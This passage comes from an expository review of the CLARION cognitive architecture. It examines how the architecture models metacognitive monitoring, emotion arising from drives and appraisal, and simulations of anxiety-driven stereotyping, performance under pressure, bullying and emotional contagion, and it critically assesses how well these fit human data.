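where $P_{TL}$ is the probability that the top level determines the response. With no drive at all, the agent uses its explicit rules 58% of the time. This rises to a peak of about 61% when the drive is around 0.26, then falls to 40% when the drive reaches 1. So a slightly worried agent thinks a little more carefully than a relaxed one, while a very frightened agent relies more on habit.

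With these values, the climber would use explicit rules about 49% of the time at a danger drive of 0.82, and about 59% after the MCS halves her avoidance gain. The values come from a different task, so this is only an illustration. It does suggest why the same fear might affect two climbers differently. When fear reduces the use of explicit rules, an expert has good habits to fall back on, but a beginner may still depend on instructions she learned that morning.

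The tutorials present the curve inconsistently. Wilson and colleagues apply it to $P_{BL}$, the probability of using the bottom level, when they state it in general terms, but to $P_{TL}$ in the simulation. The two probabilities add up to 1, so if one follows an inverted U, the other follows an upright U. Under the general version, strong fear would therefore push the agent towards its rules instead of away from them, as it does in the simulation. The simulation's version fits their interpretation of $P_{TL}$ as cognitive control, which anxiety is supposed to weaken. Still, a curve that can be applied to either level can fit opposite results, so it is a real prediction only if the modeller chooses the level in advance.

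### Mostly implicit, and mostly built in

Wilson and colleagues claim that the implicit bottom level of the MCS is usually effectively in control, because metacognition is often fast and effortless. The climber's MCS could use her drive strengths to set the goal of retreating, without an explicit rule such as "when afraid, go down".

They rely here on Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn, who argued in 1996 that people select their strategies implicitly even when the strategies themselves are explicit. A pupil can describe how to work out 17 × 6, but she may never notice having decided to calculate it instead of searching her memory. As Sun and colleagues summarise the argument, deliberately supervising every mental step would use up attention and interfere with the task. That is a good reason to expect some implicit control, but it doesn't establish how much. In 2005, Sun and colleagues took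 a milder position than the tutorials do, saying that metacognitive knowledge need not be entirely implicit or entirely explicit and is probably a mixture.

Sun and colleagues also allow modellers to train the MCS before a simulation begins, to represent instincts or earlier learning. This is reasonable when simulating an adult who already knows how to manage her own thinking. But a successful simulation may then show what a competent MCS does without explaining how people acquire one.

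Researchers disagree about whether a mind needs a separate metacognitive subsystem. ACT-R and Soar, two older architectures, had no such subsystem when Sun and colleagues were writing, though modellers could build some metacognition out of the architectures' ordinary rules. This may be the better explanation, because it gets metacognition from mechanisms the architecture already needs, while CLARION adds a module for each job. Sun and colleagues reply that simplicity matters little if an architecture can't reproduce most of what people do. The reply is fair, but it depends on the other architectures failing, which the paper argues in general terms without building the rival models.

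### What the monitoring buffer records

Most of the modules described so far regulate the other subsystems. The monitoring buffer holds information about how those subsystems are working. Sun and colleagues divide it into separate sections for ACS performance, NACS performance, ACS learning and NACS learning, along with some others. Each section covers both the implicit and the explicit level.

The performance sections record the strengths of the leading conclusions and also their relative strengths:

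$$RS_i=\frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

$S_i$ is the strength of conclusion $i$, and $RS_i$, its relative strength, is its share of the total, which gives a simple measure of certainty. If one conclusion has a strength of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, its relative strength is 0.8. If the other two have 0.7 and 0.5, its relative strength is only 0.4, even though its own strength is unchanged.

This is enough to make CLARION metacognitive on a fairly generous definition. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) require a metacognitive system to use a model of itself when interacting with itself, and they accept statistics about the system's behaviour as such a model. Higher-order theories of consciousness may well require more than statistics.

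### Simulating a feeling of getting warm

Sun and colleagues tested the buffer on an experiment that Janet Metcalfe published in 1986. She gave 134 psychology students a story containing a puzzle. Every ten seconds, they wrote down how close they felt to the answer, from 0 ("cold") to 10 (certain). The 43 students who found the correct solution gave lower ratings just before answering than the 44 who settled on a wrong one, the opposite of what one would expect. The difference was statistically significant for the last rating and for the last two together, but not for the last three.

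Metcalfe proposed that the successful students were less certain because they had thought of several plausible answers and were still weighing them. The others had thought of only one. They felt confident because they had nothing to compare it with, but a single unexamined idea was more likely to be wrong.

In the CLARION version, the MCS first filters out irrelevant information, such as the time and place, and selects a reasoning method. The NACS then looks for an answer. Some simulated students have many rules that link events in the story to possible answers, and others have few. If one answer has a relative strength above 0.5 and is stronger than its competitors, the ACS retrieves and reports it. When the goal is to report warmth, another ACS rule reads the chosen answer's relative strength from the monitoring buffer and reports it.

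The simulated students who were right gave an average final warmth rating of 3.3, compared with 5.2 for those who were wrong, so CLARION reproduced the direction of Metcalfe's result. This is less surprising than it was in people, because the modellers followed Metcalfe's explanation when they gave the two groups different numbers of rules, and more competing answers automatically mean lower relative strengths. The simulation shows that her explanation works when spelled out in detail, but it does little to rule out other explanations.

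The reporting rule is more interesting for an account of self-awareness because it lets a CLARION agent report how its own thinking is going, based on a measurement of that thinking. Sun and colleagues contrast this with ACT-R, which would calculate something similar while choosing an answer but, by design, would not give the model access to the result. On their view, an agent can report a quantity that affects its behaviour only if the architecture makes that quantity available to a reporting process.

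### Noticing a lack of knowledge

In another simulation, published by Sun, Zhang and Mathews in 2006, the MCS intervenes as well as monitors. The simulation models how people sometimes draw conclusions from their own ignorance. Asked whether Henry Kissinger was 6 feet 6 inches tall, one person reasoned that if he had been, they would have known he was very tall, and since they didn't know this, he probably wasn't.

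Wilson and colleagues describe how the simulation works, using the question of whether a river is long:

1. The MCS sets the goal of "regular inference", and the ACS directs the NACS to reason about the question step by step.
2. If a conclusion becomes active enough, with a threshold of 0.1, the ACS retrieves it as the answer.
3. If activation in the NACS is uniformly low, the monitoring buffer registers this, and the MCS changes the goal to "lack-of-knowledge inference".
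4. The ACS then checks how many of the agent's rules point to the conclusion "long river". If there are many, it answers no. If there are none, it gives no definite answer.

Someone who knows dozens of long rivers can reasonably treat a river's absence from the ones they know as evidence that it isn't long, but someone who knows nothing about rivers can't. The simulated people followed this pattern, answering no when they had plenty of relevant knowledge and withholding an answer when they had little.

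The simulation matches the human evidence only qualitatively, because that evidence consists of a few recorded answers, with no error rates or response times to reproduce. But it demonstrates a full metacognitive cycle, in which the MCS detects something about the agent's reasoning and redirects it. It also captures a mistake that people could plausibly make, since an expert on European rivers might wrongly deny that an unfamiliar Siberian river is long.

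### Drive strengths and the monitoring buffer

Both simulations monitor reasoning, but it is much less clear that CLARION monitors motivation in the same way. In the earlier tutorial, Wilson and colleagues list the buffer's contents as information about the current state and goal, performance statistics for the ACS and NACS, and the parameters that the MCS can change. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 list gives statistics on performance and learning, the parameter settings, and "etc." Neither list mentions drive strengths.

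The MCS uses drive strengths to set goals, generate rewards, filter information and balance the two levels, but it doesn't receive them through the monitoring buffer. In Sun and colleagues' diagram of the MCS, the drives enter alongside the state and the goal, and the monitoring buffer is a separate component. Sun's book *Anatomy of the Mind* (2016) still separates goal setting from the buffer, at least in its chapter headings, as listed by Barnes & Noble.

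The buffer may still hold drive strengths. The "etc." leaves room for them, as do the further sections that Sun and colleagues mention, citing Sun's 2003 specification of CLARION. A modeller could add an entry for each drive without changing anything else. However, the simulations of warmth and missing knowledge don't need such entries, so they provide no evidence that the buffer has them.

This affects what the climber could report about herself. An ACS rule like the one for warmth could take her current goal or her certainty about the route from the buffer. To report how strong her fear was, the rule would need a buffer entry for the danger drive. The closest entry might be the avoidance gain, if the buffer's record of adjustable parameters includes it. But a gain of 0.5 would be a poor guide to her fear, because the buffer would also show 0.5 if she were at home with her danger drive at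 its baseline of 0.1.

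## How emotion arises from drives, actions and appraisal

The climber's drive to avoid danger has a strength of 0.82, but a strong drive is only part of fear. In *Emotion*, Sun, Wilson and Lynch propose that she might feel terror or slight unease, depending on what she can do about the danger. Whether she recognises the feeling as fear depends on how she reasons about her situation.

### An emotion without a module

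Sun, Wilson and Lynch regard an emotion as the joint result of what all four CLARION subsystems do in a particular situation, together with bodily reactions and readiness to act. CLARION has no separate emotion module. In the earlier paper *Implicit cognition, emotion, and meta-cognitive control*, Sun and Mathews (2012) asked how emotional and metacognitive processes each divide into implicit and explicit parts, with emotional distractions as their main case. Sun, Wilson and Lynch credit them with the idea that emotion emerges from the whole system and the claim that emotional processing happens mainly at the implicit level.

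The argument against an emotion module is that an architecture that really describes the mind should account for emotion without significant additions. If researchers had to add a part for each new phenomenon, the architecture would be more like a programming language, in which they could build any model they wanted. CLARION's own account of emotion only partly meets this demanding standard.

Lebiere, Stocco and colleagues, by contrast, propose adding two linked modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment, to the Common Model of Cognition, a developing consensus about what a humanlike mind requires. A separate module would give emotion a definite location that other processes could access. In CLARION, no single variable is the climber's fear, so a process that represented her fear would have to combine information from several sources.

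Sun and colleagues divide emotion into three aspects:

| Aspect | Where it happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive affect** | MS, ACS and MCS, mainly at the implicit level | a fast positive or negative response of some intensity |
| **Deliberative appraisal** | NACS | an assessment of the situation, recommended goals and an emotion label |
| **Coping and action** | mainly MS, ACS and MCS | goals and behaviour that deal with the situation or the feeling |

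### Action potentials

Reactive affect depends on drive strengths and on what Sun and colleagues call action potentials, which are unrelated to the nerve impulses of the same name. Action potentials come from the ACS's Q values, which estimate how well the available actions will meet the agent's needs. A climber with a firm hold and an easy next move has a high action potential, but it becomes low if the hold breaks and she can't find another.

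The ACS normally takes the current goal as one of its inputs. To compute action potentials, Sun and colleagues allow the network to use drive strengths instead of the goal, because the agent may not have chosen a goal yet. The climber can therefore feel alarmed before she has decided what to do.

The paper is less clear about how to get from many Q values to one action potential. A modeller could use the Q value of the best available action, but it matters which need that action serves. If the climber can retreat but can't finish the route, her prospects are good for safety and bad for recognition. A separate action potential for each drive would probably be best.

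### Four combinations of need and prospects

Sun and colleagues describe the affect they expect from each combination of drive strength and action potential:

| Drive strength | Action potential | Reactive affect |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | from highly positive to slightly negative |
| High | Low | from slightly negative to very negative |
| Low | High | positive |
| Low | Low | neither very positive nor very negative |

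The ranges are wide partly because approach and avoidance drives behave differently. The climber's affect should be positive if she badly wants recognition and is likely to get it, but still slightly negative if she badly needs to avoid danger and is likely to manage it. Sun and colleagues hold that a strong avoidance drive causes some anxiety or fear whatever the action potential, so action potential matters less for avoidance drives than for approach drives. This seems right for most dangers. A driver on an icy road, for example, may be fairly confident of getting home and still not enjoy the journey.

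The paper does not turn the table into a formula. It says that the size of the affect differs between drives and may depend on context, and it refers readers to Wilson's 2012 doctoral thesis for details. A made-up formula for avoidance drives can at least show how the four combinations fit together:

$$affect = 0.6 \times potential - ds$$

Here $ds$ is the strength of the drive and $potential$ is the action potential. For the climber's danger drive, this gives:

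- On the wall with a secure hold (drive 0.82, potential 0.9), affect is −0.28, which is mild anxiety.
- On the wall without a hold (drive 0.82, potential 0.2), it is −0.70, which is fear.
- On the broad ledge with an easy way down (drive 0.26, potential 0.9), it is +0.28.
- On the ledge with no obvious way off (drive 0.26, potential 0.2), it is −0.14.

In reality, losing the hold would probably strengthen the danger drive too. The example keeps the drive fixed to show that a change in what the climber can do is enough to turn unease into fear.

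The same formula would fail for approach drives because it would make good prospects feel worse the more she wanted to succeed, whereas Sun and colleagues expect elation to grow with the strength of approach drives. Multiplying the drive by the action potential would fix this, but affect would then be close to zero whenever the drive was weak, and according to the third row of the table, a contented agent with good prospects should feel positive. So approach drives need a more complicated function, and the modeller has a fair amount of freedom in choosing it.

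With a secure hold, the climber should feel slightly anxious about the drop and rather pleased about how the route is going. Sun and colleagues give no general rule for combining the two into one feeling. Perhaps they don't need one, since people report mixed feelings, but a modeller who wants a single value for positive or negative affect has to decide how to weigh the anxiety and the pleasure.

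Reactive affect influences further processing. The MCS can respond to it by adjusting the gains of the approach or avoidance drives. The affect can also become part of the input state, where a negative feeling acts as a negative stimulus. A frightened climber might then become more frightened by her own fear, even if nothing about the rock has changed.

### Appraising the situation

Many psychologists explain emotions by appraisal, a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. When two people lose the same kind of job, one may feel despair and the other relief because they appraise the loss differently. A common objection is that emotions often arise too quickly for much reasoning. CLARION avoids this objection by attributing the fast response to reactive affect and what follows to appraisal.

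Appraisal does not have to follow every feeling. Sun and colleagues say that the MCS or the ACS *may* trigger it when reactive affect occurs. The NACS then assesses the situation on four dimensions, which the group takes from the work of Klaus Scherer and his colleagues:

- **Relevance** is how good or bad the situation is for the agent, and how strongly. The NACS estimates it partly from reactive affect and partly from factual knowledge. The climber already feels bad, and she also knows that people die in falls from this height.
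- **Implications** include how likely an outcome is, how unexpected the situation was, whether it can change, and whether it fits the agent's goals. This assessment uses action potentials. If the climber can see few good moves, she will judge a fall more likely.
- **Coping potential** is the agent's sense of control, which also depends partly on action potentials.
- **Normative significance** sounds as if it should concern right and wrong, but the paper describes it as attributing a cause to the situation. The climber might blame loose rock, her own carelessness or the partner who was holding her rope.

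The NACS can draw these conclusions with its ordinary reasoning mechanisms because CLARION represents appraisal dimensions, goals and emotion terms as chunks. Suppose the climber has learned a rule that links severe harm, a high chance of that harm and little control to fear. When her assessment activates the chunks for these three conditions, the rule passes activation to the chunk "fear", which is the emotion label. Other rules might activate a goal such as "get to the ledge". The NACS can also reason from similarity, so if no rule matches her situation exactly, it can infer the label from features the situation shares with more familiar ones.

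Sun and colleagues give the example of Mary, who wants a candidate to win an election and believes the candidate will. High desirability and high likelihood lead to the label "elation". If Mary wanted the same result just as much but thought it unlikely, her appraisal would have to lead to a different label.

The dimensions add factual knowledge to what the agent already feels. A beginner hanging from a sound rope may have low action potentials, because she has no implicit knowledge of climbing and can't reach a hold. Her reactive affect is then very negative. But her instructor has told her that the rope can hold several times her weight, and she believes him, so her explicit reasoning gives a low likelihood of harm. She could say "I'm terrified, though I know I'm safe." The model has the parts needed to produce this conflict, but it does not settle whether her label should follow the affect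 or the belief, and different weightings could give "fear" or something closer to "calm".

The recommended goals go to the MCS, which adds the appraisal to its usual calculation of goal strength. The strength of "retreat" then also depends on whether retreating is feasible and how much the climber would gain from it. If she remembers that the rock below is wet, "retreat" may lose strength even though her need to avoid danger hasn't changed. The agent's response can become an input to another appraisal, so the process may repeat several times.

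### Elation, anxiety, fear and anger

Sun and colleagues sketch how several basic emotions arise. Elation comes from a positive reward, which may be unexpected, and to a lesser extent from expecting one. In the model, this happens when a strong approach drive combines with a high action potential or an actual reward. Anxiety comes from expecting a negative reward, when an avoidance drive is strong and the action potential is relatively low. In both cases, appraisal then produces the emotion's label.

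Sun and colleagues treat fear as a stronger form of anxiety, in which a more intense negative reward is expected. As support, they cite clinical and physiological research that has often failed to separate the two clearly, and a measure of "pure fear" that also predicted people's general tendency to be anxious. But in ordinary use, fear and anxiety often differ in kind. A woman may be mildly afraid of the wasp on her plate and extremely anxious about next week's test results. If only intensity counted, she would be anxious about the wasp and afraid of the results. Appraisal could account for this difference by considering how definite and how close the threat is. Sun and colleagues accept that their definitions may depart from everyday usage and require some reinterpretation of it.

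Anger begins when someone behaves worse than the agent expected, and the agent loses a reward or suffers a penalty as a result. The mismatch strengthens certain drives, such as the drive for fairness. Suppose the climber discovers that her partner has been looking at his phone instead of watching the rope. She may now be angry as well as frightened, because she expected him to pay attention. The drive formula has no term for what she expected of him, so some other process presumably has to detect the mismatch first and supply it as part of the stimulus. The account also doesn't explain why people get angry with objects such as jammed printers, unless they partly expect objects to behave like people.

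### Coping with an emotion and regulating it

Coping means dealing with the demands of a situation, and in CLARION it usually works through goals. Mary could cope with the threat of her candidate losing by volunteering for the campaign, which psychologists call problem-focused coping. She could also use emotion-focused coping, such as turning off the television, which would not help the candidate but might reduce her anxiety. The climber can likewise look for a better hold or try to breathe slowly. Her ACS carries out either action, and reasoning in her NACS can help her reconsider the situation.

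Sun and colleagues distinguish four phases at which an agent can regulate an emotion. The MCS contributes to all of them, though unequally:

| Phase | What the climber might do | What the MCS does |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual** | keep her eyes off the drop | filters the inputs |
| **Motivational** | decide that the summit can wait | sets goals and adjusts the gains of drives |
| **Appraisal** | remind herself that the rope has held before | may trigger an appraisal and filter its results |
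| **Action** | stop herself from grabbing at a doubtful hold | filters the outputs |

The MCS is least directly involved in the appraisal phase. Its named functions of input filtering, goal setting and output filtering correspond closely to the other phases, but reinterpreting the danger is reasoning, which the NACS does. The MCS can select which of the NACS's conclusions are relevant enough to pass on, so in principle it could filter out an emotion label that the NACS had produced, and the climber would act without using it.

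Regulation can be implicit or explicit at any phase. The climber may deliberately avoid looking down, or her attention may shift from the drop without her deciding to move it. Sun and colleagues see no need to separate regulating an emotion from generating it. When the MCS weakens the danger drive, for example, it changes one of the quantities that determine how afraid she is, so its interventions are part of the emotion it monitors.

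### Where awareness comes in

Sun and colleagues say that reactive affect can occur before conscious awareness or without it. They cite experiments on emotional stimuli that people do not consciously see. In one set, published in 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger found that masked happy and angry faces influenced how people consumed and valued things. Such experiments support the claim that fast affective reactions occur outside awareness, but they don't show that these reactions come from drive strengths and action potentials in particular.

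Awareness enters the paper's account through deliberative appraisal, which determines how an agent consciously registers and reports an emotion. According to Sun and colleagues, "consciously recognized emotion is the outcome of deliberative appraisal." The order of events on the climb might then be as follows:

1. The drop strengthens her danger drive, and the lack of a good hold keeps her action potential low.
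2. She has a strongly negative reactive affect.
3. Her MCS uses the drive strengths to select "retreat", and she starts to move down.
4. Her NACS appraises the situation and produces the label "fear".
5. She recognises that she is afraid and can tell her partner.

The third step does not depend on the fourth, because her MCS can respond to the danger and regulate her response without classifying her state as fear. The NACS produces the label, although the MCS may have triggered the appraisal and may later use its results.

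It is harder to say whether Mary felt anything before the label. Sun and colleagues describe appraisal as producing "a label for the felt affect", which suggests that the feeling was already there. They also deny that explicit processes are the main locus of emotional experience, and refer to "unconscious experiences of emotion". But they call Mary's elation only "potentially conscious", even though she has appraised her situation. The paper therefore explains fairly clearly when an agent *recognises* an emotion, but much less clearly when the emotion feels like something.

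In *Splitting consciousness*, Winkielman and Schooler (2011) distinguish between states a person is unaware of, states the person is aware of without meta-awareness, and states the person internally articulates as their own. The climber's reactive affect could belong to either of the first two groups. She may not have experienced fear as she started down, or she may have felt it all along while thinking only about where to put her feet. The four combinations of drive strength and action potential cannot be used to tell which, because the calculation would be the same in both cases.

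An accurate label can also leave out much of what the climber feels. "Fear" would not cover her pleasure at how far she had got. Scherer, whose appraisal dimensions the model uses, has claimed that verbal labels often cannot describe an emotion.

### Does the model improve on its rivals?

Sun and colleagues claim several advantages for their model over other computational models of emotion. It is part of a detailed architecture that has undergone more than two decades of psychological testing and also explains many findings unrelated to emotion. They say that few psychologically validated models contain anything like the MS, and that theirs is unique in how it connects emotion to drives, goals, actions and metacognitive regulation.

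Connecting emotion to drives is a strength of CLARION. A model that starts from appraisal needs the assumption that the agent finds some outcomes desirable, whereas CLARION's drives give a reason why this agent wants this outcome now. CLARION also predicts that the same event will affect a person differently as their needs change. For example, food should be much more pleasing to the climber at the end of the day than just after breakfast.

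CLARION is less distinctive in integrating emotion with a general cognitive architecture. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) had already combined appraisal theory with a theory of how an agent controls its behaviour, within Soar. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, recommend modelling emotions in general cognitive architectures, so the strategy has support outside Sun's group. Sun and colleagues acknowledge another Soar-based model, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch's EMA, but dismiss it as not psychologically validated. That seems too strong, because by 2009 researchers had compared EMA's predictions about coping with the behaviour of people playing a competitive board game for money.

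CLARION is weaker at modelling the body. Sun and colleagues say that emotion fundamentally begins with physiological reactions that prepare the agent to act, but their detailed model contains no heart rate, hormones or muscle tension. Dancy has developed an architecture that connects physiology and basic affect to cognition. *The semantic pointer theory of emotion* (Kajić, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) combines physiology with appraisal and with the role of language and concepts in constructing emotions. These approaches could in principle include the climber's racing heart, which she might notice before anything else.

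The claim that CLARION needs no significant additions is hard to assess. It reuses its existing drives, Q values and reasoning mechanisms, but someone still has to supply the functions that turn them into affect and the rules that turn appraisals into labels. This problem is common. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 architectures and found that publications often don't make clear whether an ability comes from the architecture itself or from something its developers built for one application.

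Sun and colleagues call their account "admittedly still preliminary". They support it partly with earlier simulations. *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010), for example, models how social anxiety affects stereotyping. A simulation like this can support the link between avoidance drives and loss of control even if the agent never labels its anxiety. Testing the whole model would require a task that measures people's needs, their prospects of meeting them, what they feel and how they label the feeling.

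## Simulations of anxiety, pressure, bullying and emotional contagion

Sun's group has published several simulations of how motivation or emotion changes people's performance or choices. A 2010 model of racial stereotyping is a good example. The human experiment it is based on recorded participants' mistakes and asked how anxious they were, so comparing the model with the experiment shows which of the two CLARION explains.

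### Guns, tools and an audience

The psychologist Alan Lambert and his colleagues published the experiment in 2003. Their 127 participants sorted pictures of objects into guns and tools. After 48 practice trials, some participants learned that their answers would stay confidential, and others learned that they would have to discuss their answers with everyone in the room. In the main test, a black or white face appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a gun or tool for 100 milliseconds. Participants had about half a second to press a button, and each completed 384 trials.

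Participants mistook a tool for a gun on 24% of trials after a black face and 22% after a white face. They mistook a gun for a tool on 19% of trials after a black face and 21% after a white face. These differences are small but statistically reliable. The stereotyped pattern was stronger among people who expected an audience, who also reported more anxiety than the private group (an average of 1.89 against 1.32).

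Lambert's team wanted to know whether the audience strengthened the stereotype or weakened people's ability to override it. They used process dissociation, which assumes that a person either controls a response, and so gets it right whatever the face, or loses control and follows a bias. After a black face, a bias towards answering "gun" gives the correct answer for guns but the wrong one for tools. Control is therefore the proportion of guns identified correctly minus the proportion of tools mistaken for guns. If those proportions are 83% and 22%, control is 0.61. Control fails on the other 39% of trials, and since 22 is about 56% of 39, the bias towards "gun" is 0.56.

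On this measure, expecting an audience reduced control from 0.60 to 0.53, while the bias after a black face stayed at 0.56. People seemed to have the same habit but be less able to stop it.

### How the model loses control

Wilson and colleagues translate this explanation almost directly into CLARION. They model control as the use of explicit rules at the top level of the ACS, and a failure of control as the use of the neural network at the bottom level. The rules identify objects by features such as shape and handle length. The network has learned to respond to skin colour, because they trained it on 500,000 trials in which a black face came with a gun about 56% of the time and a white face about half the time.

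The MS contains a single drive, honour, which the modellers chose because the audience makes social norms more pressing. Its strength is

$$ds_{honour}=\tanh(kx)$$

where $x$ is the agent's predisposition to social anxiety, from 0 to 5, and $k$ is 0.12 in private and 0.36 when the agent expects an audience. The function tanh rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The MCS puts the drive strength into its inverted-U curve, which gives the probability that the agent uses its rules.

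Three agents with different predispositions would come out as follows:

| Predisposition | Drive, private | Control, private | Drive, public | Control, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The audience has a large effect on the anxious agent but none on the calm one. Lambert's participants showed a similar pattern. Among those who reported above-median anxiety, control was 0.60 in private and 0.51 when they expected an audience. Among the less anxious, it was 0.60 and 0.57, which was not a significant difference.

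The simulation uses neither the NACS nor action potentials, so it tests only one part of CLARION's theory of emotion, the link between a strong avoidance drive and a loss of explicit control.

### How good the match is

Wilson and colleagues ran 128 simulated agents, 64 in each group, through the same 384 trials. The averages are close to the human ones:

| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mistaken for a gun after a black face | 24% | 24.7% |
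| Tool mistaken for a gun after a white face | 22% | 21.9% |
| Gun mistaken for a tool after a black face | 19% | 19.4% |
| Gun mistaken for a tool after a white face | 21% | 22.3% |
| Control, private group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Control, public group | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Much of this agreement was built into the model. The modellers took the network's bias from Lambert's estimates, and they chose the two values of $k$ because he had found that the audience mainly affected anxious people. They cite the Yerkes–Dodson law for the shape of the inverted-U curve, but the law doesn't determine its three coefficients. Including the two training rates, the spread in bias between agents and the temperature, they had to choose at least nine numbers, which is more than the eight error rates measured in the experiment (one for each pairing of face and object in each group).

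That count is slightly unfair, because the modellers did not tune all nine numbers freely. But even four numbers are nearly enough to predict the error rates, by multiplying how often control fails in each group by the bias after each face. With an audience, for example, control fails on 47% of trials and the bias after a black face is 0.56, so people should mistake a tool for a gun on about 26% of those trials. The full simulation gives 27%. CLARION adds an explanation of why control fails, but we can't tell from the error rates alone that the cause is an honour drive.

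The simulation matches the human data less well on how much an audience increases stereotyping. One way to measure stereotyping is to add the extra mistakes with tools after a black face to the extra mistakes with guns after a white face. In the simulation, this total is 5.3 percentage points in private and 6.2 with an audience. The human figures, calculated from Lambert's rounded estimates of control and bias, are about 2 and 7. Stereotyping was also only marginally significant in the human private group (F = 3.74, p = .058), but clearly significant in the simulated one (F = 22.26).

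The model's bias is the same in both groups, so its stereotyping can grow only in proportion to how often control fails. Control fails on 40% of trials in one group and 48% in the other, which allows an increase of about a fifth. In people, the bias towards "gun" after a white face also fell, from 0.53 to 0.49, though this may be chance. Wilson and colleagues report that the audience had no effect on bias, but they also report a significant interaction between face and audience for the same measure, which would mean that the audience did change the gap between black and white faces. If the interaction was not reported in error, the model omits a real effect of the audience on bias.

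Wilson and colleagues conclude that the simulation supports the idea that stereotyped errors come from weaker control rather than a stronger habit. This conclusion seems too strong, since they held the habit constant from the start. A fairer test would have included a second model in which anxiety strengthens the habit and leaves control unchanged, but the paper doesn't report one.

The best evidence for the model is probably its pattern of individual differences. Among both people and simulated agents, bias predicted stereotyped errors especially well in those who were anxious and expected an audience. In the model, this happens because a strong drive causes the bottom level, which contains the bias, to handle more trials. The prediction isn't fully independent, because the modellers had already used the link between anxiety and the audience to set the drive, but they didn't build this correlation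 in directly.

Someone trying to reproduce the simulation would find discrepancies between its published descriptions. The network has ten hidden units in the 2010 paper but five in the earlier tutorial by Wilson and colleagues. The tutorial also lists a significant joint effect of face and audience on control, while the paper finds none. The paper is more likely to be right about this, because the tutorial's control figures barely differ between black and white faces.

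### Performance under pressure

People often do worse when more depends on the result, and psychologists have two main explanations. According to distraction theories, pressure causes worries that take up the attention a task requires, as when a pupil loses track of a sum in an exam. According to explicit-monitoring theories, pressure makes people attend to the steps of a skill they perform better without attention, as when a practised golfer starts thinking about her wrists.

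The two theories seem to have opposite implications for CLARION, since distraction should weaken the explicit level and monitoring should strengthen it. Sun's group published a first model of performance under pressure in 2009. *A Mechanistic Account of Stress-Induced Performance Degradation* (Wilson and Sun, 2020; journal issue 2021) combines elements of the existing theories with motivation and metacognition, and is the better guide to the group's present view.

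The inverted-U curve might explain both cases. Mild pressure would push the golfer up the rising side of the curve, so that she uses too many explicit rules, while severe pressure would push the pupil down the far side, so that he uses too few. With the coefficients from the stereotype simulation, however, the rising side adds less than 3 percentage points to the use of rules, which looks too little to ruin a golfer's swing. A modeller would need a steeper curve for her than for Lambert's participants. If every task can have its own curve, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory, particularly as pressure sometimes improves performance.

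A more discriminating test would compare tasks that rely equally on the explicit level but involve different kinds of thinking. DeCaro, Rotar and colleagues (2010) reasoned that worries are a sort of inner speech, so pressure should do most harm to mathematics problems that rely on verbal working memory. A curve that only sets the balance between implicit and explicit processing can't predict this difference. CLARION would need another mechanism, such as worries that take up space in working memory. ACT-R modellers have tried something similar by representing anxiety as worry in a simulation of people doing repeated subtraction. Comparing the two kinds of model on the same data would be more informative than showing again that one of them fits well.

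### Assigned goals, mental disorders and a general framework

Motivation can also come from an instruction. Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012), in *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, used CLARION to explore how being given a goal affects performance in the Kanfer–Ackerman task, a simplified air traffic control exercise that psychologists use to study how people learn skills. They attribute the effect to mechanisms already in the architecture.

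A year earlier, Sun, Wilson and Mathews had proposed that CLARION could also account for certain mental disorders. The architecture is suited to this because its settings can be too high or too low. For example, an agent whose avoidance gain was always 2 would respond to ordinary situations with drives suited to emergencies. Because it is easy to find a setting that produces something resembling a symptom, a stronger test is whether the same setting also explains how patients perform on tasks unrelated to the symptom.

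Dai, Sun and Bugrov (2022) make the broadest claim in *A unified framework for interpreting a range of motivation-performance phenomena*. They argue that many of the seemingly incompatible findings about motivation from different fields can be reconciled, and they simulate results from different studies within one architecture. The more the drives, gains and curves keep their values from one study to the next, the better each new study tests the framework. If the modellers reset them each time, the simulations have mainly terminology in common.

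### Bullying and emotional contagion

Wilson and Sun modelled victims of school bullying in about 2014. Bullying is harder to model than the gun-and-tool task because a victim has time to think. A boy who expects to meet a bully at the bus stop can consider what the bully wants and whether a teacher would help, and decide whether to report the bullying, walk home another way or try not to think about it. In CLARION, this involves appraisal and coping as well as drives.

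If a model predicts which of these responses children choose, that is evidence about the steps from appraisal to action, but weaker evidence about emotion. Several appraisals can lead to the same choice. A boy who walks home another way may be frightened or angry, or may have worked out that the other road is safer. A modeller who has data only on choices may therefore predict them correctly from the wrong appraisals.

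Emotional contagion is the spread of an emotion from one person to another. Sun, Allen and Werbin published a CLARION model of it in 2022, following a 2016 conference paper by Allen and Sun. The model is meant to explain the emotion itself, whereas in the stereotype simulation emotion is a cause of something else.

Researchers can measure emotional contagion by people's expressions, by the words they write or by asking them how they feel. Only the last is a report of feeling, and to match it the modeller also needs a rule for turning the agent's affect into a questionnaire answer. The simplest rule would copy the affect directly, so that 0.6 became a rating of 6 out of 10. A model with this rule might fit the ratings very well, but it would assume that people can report all of their affect, so it could not represent an emotion that someone has without noticing.

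### Who has checked the results

Ron Sun is an author of every CLARION simulation described here. Outside assessments of the architecture, such as the 2026 review that compared it with ACT-R, are mostly about its breadth. Nobody outside Sun's group appears to have published a replication of the anxiety or pressure results, or a detailed criticism of how well the simulations fit the data. This is common for cognitive architectures, which take a long time to learn, but it means the choices of drive, curve and training data have had little independent scrutiny.

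In a simple replication, someone could keep the honour drive and the curve exactly as the 2010 paper gives them, change only the rules and the habit to suit a new task, and predict how much an audience would impair performance. If the prediction failed, that would show that the original numbers applied to Lambert's experiment and not to people in general.

### Reported anxiety and the simulated drive

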